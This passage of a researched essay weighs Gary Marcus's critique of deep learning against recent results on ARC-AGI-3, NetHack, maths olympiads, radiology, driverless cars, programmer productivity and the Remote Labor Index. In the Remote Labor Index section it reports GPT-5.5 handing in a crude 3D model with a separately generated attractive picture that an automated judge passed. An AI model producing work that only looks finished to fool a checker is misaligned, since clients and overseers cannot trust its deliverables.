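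These checks make an error very unlikely, but nobody yet understands the whole argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

This result is the best evidence against the claim that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to be easy for it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the problem to watch.

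It is harder to establish how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge, a number theorist, wrote that he had steered the research towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was itself new. He credited Claude with dozens of surprising steps after that, and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also wrote that the argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. That is compatible with the critics' view that models extend what people have written, but much human mathematics does too. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and outsiders cannot repeat the research from the proof alone.

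### What remains of the critics' claim

The evidence no longer supports the strong claim that neural networks can only blend familiar answers. Ordinary networks can solve the SCAN problem, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3 to over 90 per cent in 19 months, and nobody had written down the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Marcus can still object that several of these systems also use search or a proof checker, but that objection concerns only where the ability comes from.

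ARC Prize argues that current methods can reliably automate a task if the model's training covers the subject and its answers can be checked. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other field, so the signatories of the Leiden declaration had good reason to object to using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. Results on SCAN and ARC also suggest that networks improve fastest on the kinds of novel problems their developers have anticipated.

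One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, reported that Anthropic's newest model still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors or invented facts. The weaknesses have therefore become harder to describe. One simple example is no longer enough to show them, and critics need careful comparisons with skilled people.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A success would be hard to explain by similarity to the training text, but the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from, since much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models need.

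## Do the gains come from neural networks or from the tools attached to them?

Many of the strongest AI systems combine a neural network with ordinary programs, such as a search procedure or a proof checker, so both sides can claim to have been right. Marcus can say that the networks needed the symbolic methods he had asked for, and defenders of deep learning can say that the networks do the difficult work. If most of the recent gains came from cheap software around the models, investors have less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training larger ones.

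### Marcus's claim about recent progress

In May 2026, Marcus wrote that symbolic tools were "likely" responsible for much of the recent progress. His examples were code interpreters, which run programs that a model writes; verification, the automatic checking of answers; and harnesses, the software that feeds a model information, runs its tools and manages its memory. He thought these tools vindicated neurosymbolic AI, another name for the hybrids he had long recommended.

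Marcus had been less cautious a month earlier in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which discussed the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He pointed to a 3,167-line section with 486 IF-THEN branch points and concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic.

The branch count is poor evidence because almost every large program is full of IF-THEN statements. The rules in an expert system contained a specialist's knowledge, whereas most branches in an ordinary program handle routine matters such as file formats and error messages. The count also doesn't show how well an older model would do inside the same software. A reader of the post added that OpenAI had used simple text matching to flag harmful output from GPT-3. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, most commercial language models have been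 neurosymbolic from the start, so being neurosymbolic can't be why they improved.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also define neuro-symbolic AI broadly, as the integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and accept that many designs fit the definition. It is therefore more useful to ask what the symbolic part of each system did and how well the system worked without it.

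### Tree search in AlphaGo

AlphaGo had one network that gave each possible move a probability and another that estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A conventional search program used both to explore a tree of possible continuations. In simplified form, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P / (1 + N),

where Q is the average result of the continuations already tried after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The search tries the network's favourite moves first. As N grows, the second term shrinks, and the search relies more on what it has found.

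Marcus wrote in Nautilus that neither tree search nor deep learning alone would have been enough for Go. DeepMind tested the deep learning half of this claim in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With search, it was rated 5,185. By the usual rating formula, the version with search would lose only about one game in 200,000 to the version without it.

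AlphaGo Zero's network alone could play Go at about the level of a professional, but beating the best human players also took search. This comparison understates the role of search, because the network had learned by imitating the moves that search selected.

### NetHack from 2021 to 2026

Marcus's favourite example of a symbolic victory was the 2021 NetHack Challenge. To win NetHack, a player has to descend more than 50 levels of a dungeon, find an amulet and bring it back, and death ends the game for good. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes the entries. The winner, AutoAscend, had no neural network. Its programmers wrote strategies and rules for switching between them. For example, it stopped exploring when a monster appeared and stopped fighting when it needed emergency healing.

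AutoAscend beat RAPH, the best entry in the neural category, by nearly three to one. RAPH was a hybrid, in which hand-written rules chose between skills and a trained network handled the fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the symbolic lead at more than four to one, perhaps because it compares AutoAscend with purely neural entries. The paper's neural agents, trained on games played by AutoAscend, did better than earlier ones, but scaling alone did not close the gap.

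No entry came close to winning. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, while people who win average 6.98 million. Marcus suspected that networks could not cope with a new dungeon each time. The organizers explained the result differently, saying that programmers could easily write what they knew about NetHack into their bots, but nobody knew how best to give a network the same information, such as the advice on the NetHack Wiki.

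Language models are trained on such advice, so they start with much of the knowledge that the networks of 2021 lacked, but they still have trouble acting on it. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, the strongest of which was GPT-5. They measured progress by how often human players who reach the same point go on to win. The models averaged 0.69 per cent on this measure when they chose each basic command themselves. The average rose to 1.98 per cent when they could call 78 skills that the researchers had written in code, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84 per cent of games with the skills and 3 per cent without them.

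This is direct evidence that hand-written code can help a language model a lot, though larger models generally benefited more. In the Llama family, the smallest model got 1.7 times as deep with the skills as without them, and the largest got 3.0 times as deep, so the gains here depended on both the code and the size of the model.

Newer models need less of this help. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 20.61 per cent by the same measure in its best game on a public NetHack leaderboard, where models see only their last 16 observations and have no tools. The older GPT-5.2 scored 12.56 per cent in the best of its 37 games, even with a harness built for NetHack that provided automatic exploration and route-finding. Both scores come from best games, which depend partly on luck.

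Kenny (2026), the blogger who built that harness, later reported in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that Astra had won the game on 21 September, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. As far as he could tell, no language model had done so before. In January he had thought that someone would need to handcraft the perfect harness, but Astra wrote its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Three attempts are too few to show how reliably Astra can win, and it played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Kenny also calls the run "open book, including the source", so Astra apparently did not have to rely on what it had learned in training.

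A language model can now win NetHack in a dungeon it has never seen, which is evidence against the explanation Marcus gave in 2022. This does not refute his case for hybrids, because Astra won with the help of conventional code.

### AlphaProof and the 2025 Olympiad

Mathematics offers a closer comparison between systems with and without symbolic tools. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

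AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them. Its training started from about a million problems in ordinary language, which a language model translated into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs of these statements, Lean checked each attempt, and training reinforced the choices that led to accepted proofs. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants have nine hours over two days.

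AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a program that deduces everything that follows from a diagram. When the program gets stuck, the model suggests a new point or line to add. DeepMind tested the parts of the first version on 30 Olympiad geometry problems. The deduction program solved 14 alone, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained model. GPT-4 without the program solved none. Days after the 2024 result, *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) used the two systems as its leading examples, and both are good examples of neurosymbolic AI.

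OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Their models read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

| System | Year | Language of the proofs | Help during the contest | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Mostly Lean | Proof checker, search, human translation of the problems | Two prominent mathematicians |
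| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | Ordinary language | No tools or internet, according to OpenAI | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Ordinary language | Several lines of reasoning in parallel, general hints in its instructions | The Olympiad's official markers |

Google also gave Gemini a selection of good solutions to earlier problems. The company said the model worked in ordinary language from start to finish, which would rule out a proof checker, but it was less clear than OpenAI about whether the model used other tools. Neither company published enough for outsiders to reproduce the result.

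These results show that a language model can reach gold-medal level without a proof checker, but not that symbolic tools had become useless. The start-up Harmonic also solved five of the six problems that year with Aristotle, a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. All three systems failed on the sixth problem.

Some of the improvement can also come from a harness with nothing symbolic in it. The testing site MathArena gave Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro only 13 of the 42 points. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang of the University of California, Los Angeles, then had the same model draft a proof, look for mistakes and revise it until it passed repeated checks. By their own marking it solved five problems, although in the first version of their work they suggested a general approach for two of them. The checker was the same language model, following instructions in English. Marcus's list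 therefore combines different things, because not every harness or verification step is symbolic AI.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison for a recent model. Its games use a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score for each level is based on (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the number a typical successful person takes. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent on that level, and later levels count for more.

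ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, which differ in what the model can remember:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Its private reasoning disappears between requests.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing context. It preserves the private reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, condenses it into a summary.

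The first harness is like playing chess when you forget everything after each move and have only a notebook to rely on. Neither harness includes a code interpreter, a search program or any information about the games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best for each harness, but they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

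OpenAI had found the same problem with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every action, and that the harness dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. Preserving the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself and found an even larger gap in percentage points.

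The gap shows that a benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. The adapter adds memory that mostly holds the network's own reasoning, so the gap does not support Marcus's claim that symbolic tools produced the gain. It also does not show that 62.7 per cent is Astra's real ability, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removes something they normally rely on. ARC Prize still wants to use the Standard harness because it treats all companies alike and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

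Better models also made a large difference when the harness stayed the same. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games and Astra 62.7, a gain of about 55 points. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, which credited the model with the harness's effect too. OpenAI has not said how much of the 55-point gain came from a larger network and how much from better training, so the result does not settle whether scaling was responsible.

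Astra's notes also make the two camps harder to separate. Astra invented a compact notation for the games, writing two steps of a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus could say that it succeeded by manipulating symbols, as he had always said a mind must. His opponents could reply that a neural network came up with the notation without anyone building it in.

### What a code interpreter adds

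Fox and colleagues tested tools that fit Marcus's description better. They saved every action and every board from a game in a log, then gave GPT-5.5 increasingly powerful ways to use it. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the scores were:

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Score |
|---|---|
| Read the log | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

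The Python interpreter added 11 points, the largest gain. In one game with two blocks in a maze, the model wrote a simulation and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. This supports Marcus's view that conventional computation can make a language model much better at a task.

But the interpreter helped much less without the log. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 per cent with all the tools but no log. Since the log and the interpreter depend on each other, nobody can say what share of the 41.2 per cent is due to Python. The smaller steps in the table are also uncertain, because repeated runs of the same setup varied by several points. The public games may also have been in the training data of some newer models. That is one reason to be cautious about the 99.95 per cent that Strands Agents, a toolmaker, reported for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 per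 cent.

### Is a model that uses tools a hybrid?

Defenders of deep learning reply that the neural network in today's agents decides when to use a tool and what to do with it. In RAPH, by contrast, rules written by people decided when to call the neural network. When ARC Prize tested Astra with a code sandbox, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards as it met them, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

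They also point out that nobody wrote the knowledge down, as people did for expert systems. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final dragon in just over 27 hours. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The researchers supplied a standard software library for controlling a player, but no strategy, and did not intervene. Earlier systems had often used planners or skill libraries that people had designed for the game. The game was on its Easy setting, and the agents could learn from deaths that would end a game of NetHack.

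This reply is a strong argument against the idea that people must supply the rules, but a weaker one against Marcus's broader claim that a mind needs exact operations on symbols. The agents got those operations by writing programs and running them on a computer.

Sutton and LeCun oppose hybrids more firmly. A Scientific American article quotes Sutton as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and LeCun as calling neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton's objection applies to AutoAscend's strategies, but hardly to a Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of any game. LeCun's is hard to reconcile with AlphaProof, which learned from Lean's checks of its proofs, unless he meant only that symbolic rules can't be trained by small adjustments, as weights are.

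Another common reply is that nobody calls a person with a calculator a hybrid. That is true, but schools ban calculators from some exams to find out what pupils can do alone, and a researcher who wants to know what neural networks can learn has to take the tools away for the same reason. A company buying an AI system can ignore the question of credit, just as an employer usually cares only whether the sums are right. Because its human testers had no code interpreter, ARC Prize treats Astra's results with the sandbox as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

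### The comparison that would settle it

To divide the credit, researchers would have to test an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each with and without a given tool. Suppose the older model scores 10 per cent without a code interpreter and 20 with it, while the newer one scores 30 without it and 80 with it. Of the total gain of 70 points, the newer model accounts for 20 on its own and the interpreter for 10. The other 40 appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be credited to either one alone. If tools explained most of recent progress, as Marcus says, the older model should gain nearly as much from the interpreter as the newer one, and the newer one should score little higher than the older one when neither has it.

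Such a test would need to repeat this for each tool, since memory, search, code and proof checking do different jobs. It would also need equal budgets, because a model without an interpreter may need far more text to do the same calculation. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the best combination does not score close to 100 per cent, unlike in the adapter, where Astra does.

Testing finished models would still not show how much they gained from tools used in training. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model partly by having programs check its mathematical answers and run its code. R1 can solve problems without tools, but it learned to do so partly from these symbolic checkers. Marcus could count this as help from symbolic AI, and his opponents could compare it to a pupil learning from an answer key. To measure the checkers' effect, a developer would have to train the same model with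 and without them. That is far more expensive than switching off a tool, and outsiders cannot do it for the leading models.

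## Does ability in tests turn into reliable work?

People who buy an AI system rarely care whether the network or its tools deserve credit for the results, but they need it to work every day on whatever input it gets. Enthusiasts made two well-known predictions about this in the 2010s. Geoffrey Hinton expected deep learning to overtake radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and Elon Musk and several carmakers promised self-driving cars. Both predictions came with dates, so we can check whether they came true.

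### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. On 420 test images, it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. A year later, John Zech and colleagues trained similar networks on X-rays from some hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals they were trained on. They had learned to recognize which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so recognizing the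 hospital helped the networks predict pneumonia in training but didn't help at new hospitals.

Accurate software does not automatically make doctors more accurate either. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, an AI system was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

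Breast screening has produced better evidence. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI software sorted mammograms by risk, so that most low-risk images needed only one radiologist to read them instead of the usual two. Screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers, with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists.

Meanwhile, demand for radiologists grew. According to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, up 48 per cent since 2015. Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together.

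Hinton's forecast about accuracy has come true for some kinds of scan. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad, because hospitals that followed it would now be short of them.

### The promise of driverless cars

In December 2015 Musk said that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars in about two years. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride services by 2021, and General Motors planned to start a robotaxi service in 2019. All three missed their dates. In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

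The official investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona showed how an unusual case can defeat such a system. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, and classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would move into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. People also failed, as Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

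After Uber sold its programme, other companies retreated too. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had expanded slowly, city by city. Its cars use detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, and can get advice from remote staff. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. Those are Waymo's own calculations, but it has published its method in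 a scientific journal, and companies have to report such crashes to the federal government.

Driverless cars, which some critics saw as a dead end in 2018, did arrive, but several years late and in a limited number of cities. Most of the companies that had promised them were no longer involved.

### Rare cases and whole jobs

A test set measures average performance on a sample of cases. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles, a sample of 10,000 miles will probably not contain it, and even a system that always fails in that situation can get a nearly perfect score.

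Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to measure the rarest and worst outcome. If the chance of a death is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is approximately

e^(−pn).

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death for us to be 95 per cent confident that they do no worse. Waymo's 127 million miles are enough to measure serious injuries, which are more common, but too few for a firm conclusion about deaths.

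Rare events can also affect a whole fleet at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across part of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies took too long. A human driver who had never seen a city-wide power cut could still have watched the other cars and edged forward.

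Jobs are also harder than tests because they consist of many tasks. In a study published in 2013, radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as consulting other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a machine did all the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could do at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 times as much work. Hospitals may order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper, which would use up much of the time saved.

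### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on AI and programming, found that AI slowed developers down. This happened even though programming should suit AI better than medicine or driving, since a developer can run the code, see whether it works and try again. In the experiment, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

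The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. But they took 19 per cent longer with AI. The study involved few people, and the likely range ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Even so, the developers' mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR, which ran the experiment, started a larger one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study took 18 per cent less time with AI, while the 47 new developers took 4 per cent less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

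METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the average understates the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded times unreliable. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but cannot say how large.

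A study inside a company avoids some of these problems, because it can follow everyone's normal work for years. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each engineer got accepted per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

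A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, kept growing with experience, and had roughly doubled after about nine months. The announcement itself made little difference. Under the strictest controls, the gain was 50 per cent. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The changes developers made also got larger, so they had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

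The gain was mostly in newer codebases and barely appeared in the oldest. That may help explain METR's first result, since its developers worked on mature projects they knew well. Better AI probably also contributed to the difference. Programmers in the company study used several generations of newer models, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

The main problem was reviewing the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but some flaws in code take years to cause problems. The researchers warn that this company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on how much its developers could use it, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an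 average.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, through to the versions they released to users. They compared each developer who took up AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, output grew as follows:

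| What the researchers counted | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links. Writing code is one stage, but people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare a release. If those stages don't speed up, they hold back the rest. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one can do little to replace the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, the output of a stage is

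Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is what the AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises Y by about 21 per cent. Increasing A without limit raises it by only 26 per cent. To get much further, a company has to make the human part faster or remove the need for it, as automated review was beginning to do in the company that He and colleagues studied.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet; the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit may be. Still, it shows that the volume of code is a poor measure of how much useful software people get.

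### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI can finish a whole job. The researchers hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork to supply examples of paid work they had done, and kept the 240 suitable projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, advertising videos, sound editing and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's instructions, any files the freelancer was given and the finished work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

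An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agree about 94 per cent of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| AI system | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
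| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

At the benchmark's launch, the most common faults were amateurish quality and unfinished work, such as videos that stopped too early. Less than eight months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent for Fable 5, or 38 of 240 projects, compared with six at launch. The Decoder gave a slightly higher score, 16.1 per cent.

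Some of the rise came from changes to the setup. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The newer tests raised that limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave agents more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours. They also added a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it improved. As with the two harnesses of ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on the setup as well as the model.

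The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, tuned on older models. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's bathroom designs shows how this can happen. The client had asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program, and current agents are bad at that. Companies that rely on AI to check AI could make the same mistake.

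Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20 per cent, and perhaps under 10, on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. His guess remains untested because no Mythos model was on the leaderboard in July. The best available comparison is Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, which scored between 10 and 20 per cent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after those scores, so the current record could be higher than 20 per cent. In any case, the rate rose sixfold in less than a year, which gives little support to anyone who expected it to stay low.

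A low success rate can still be useful when checking is easy. Suppose a client lets an AI try first and hires a person if it fails. Let p be the chance of success, T the time a person needs for the project and c the time it takes to instruct the AI and check the result. On average, the client saves time only if

c < p · T.

For the median project and Fable 5's success rate, p · T is 0.158 × 11.5, or about 1.8 hours. At a 50 per cent success rate, it would be nearly six hours. This favours programming, where automatic tests find many mistakes in seconds, over work that only an expert can judge. The calculation doesn't apply to driving, because a person can't inspect the result before the car acts.

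Epoch AI doubts that even a high score would mean that AI could do whole jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the index and two similar tests consist of well-defined, largely self-contained tasks. The index also leaves out projects that require the freelancer to talk to the client, but an employee often has to find out what the client really wants or discover that the task is the wrong one.

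Epoch AI then tried AI on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. In February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho had found that AI failed all of his own tasks. Progress was fast here too, but Hong found in November that newer models still fell short of the standard for an employee. A report that is two-thirds right may save a colleague time, or it may take longer to fix than to write.

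Clients are still paying freelancers. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from the message that AI and freelancers go together, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelancers. Larger AI projects also don't rule out losses elsewhere on the site.

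### The claim that 95 per cent of company pilots fail

In July 2025 the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project published *The GenAI Divide*, which said that 95 per cent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers reported this as a finding that 95 per cent of company pilots fail, and critics of deep learning have cited it since.

Sixty per cent of organizations had considered an AI tool built for a specific business task, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into use. The 95 per cent that had not therefore includes organizations that never tried such a tool. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. For general tools such as ChatGPT, half had run a pilot and 40 per cent had put one into use, a success rate of 80 per cent.

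NANDA also defined success strictly and had limited data. The researchers counted a tool as successful only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey answers at four conferences and reviewed about 300 public announcements of AI projects. People at conferences are not a random sample of businesses, and the researchers looked for returns over six months, which is short for a change in how a company works. NANDA had a stake in the conclusion that existing tools fall short, because it develops technology for AI agents and the report recommended systems that remember and learn.

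The report's other findings get less attention. Only 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90 per cent said they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. Any benefit from that use would hardly appear in the results of official pilots.

Larger surveys also show slow financial returns, but not near-total failure. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before. McKinsey relies on managers' reports and sells advice on adopting AI, which, if anything, probably raises the figure.

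The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader sample, including many small firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. An earlier version of the Census question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services and gave much lower figures, so comparing old and new answers would exaggerate the speed of adoption. Even on the newer question, more than three-quarters of American firms did not report using AI. AI is therefore unlikely to have changed the whole economy yet, whatever the leading models can do.

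### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this slow spread is to be expected. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will stay in control of the technology and that its effects will take decades to unfold, not that it is unimportant. Luciano Floridi had used the same phrase in 2020.

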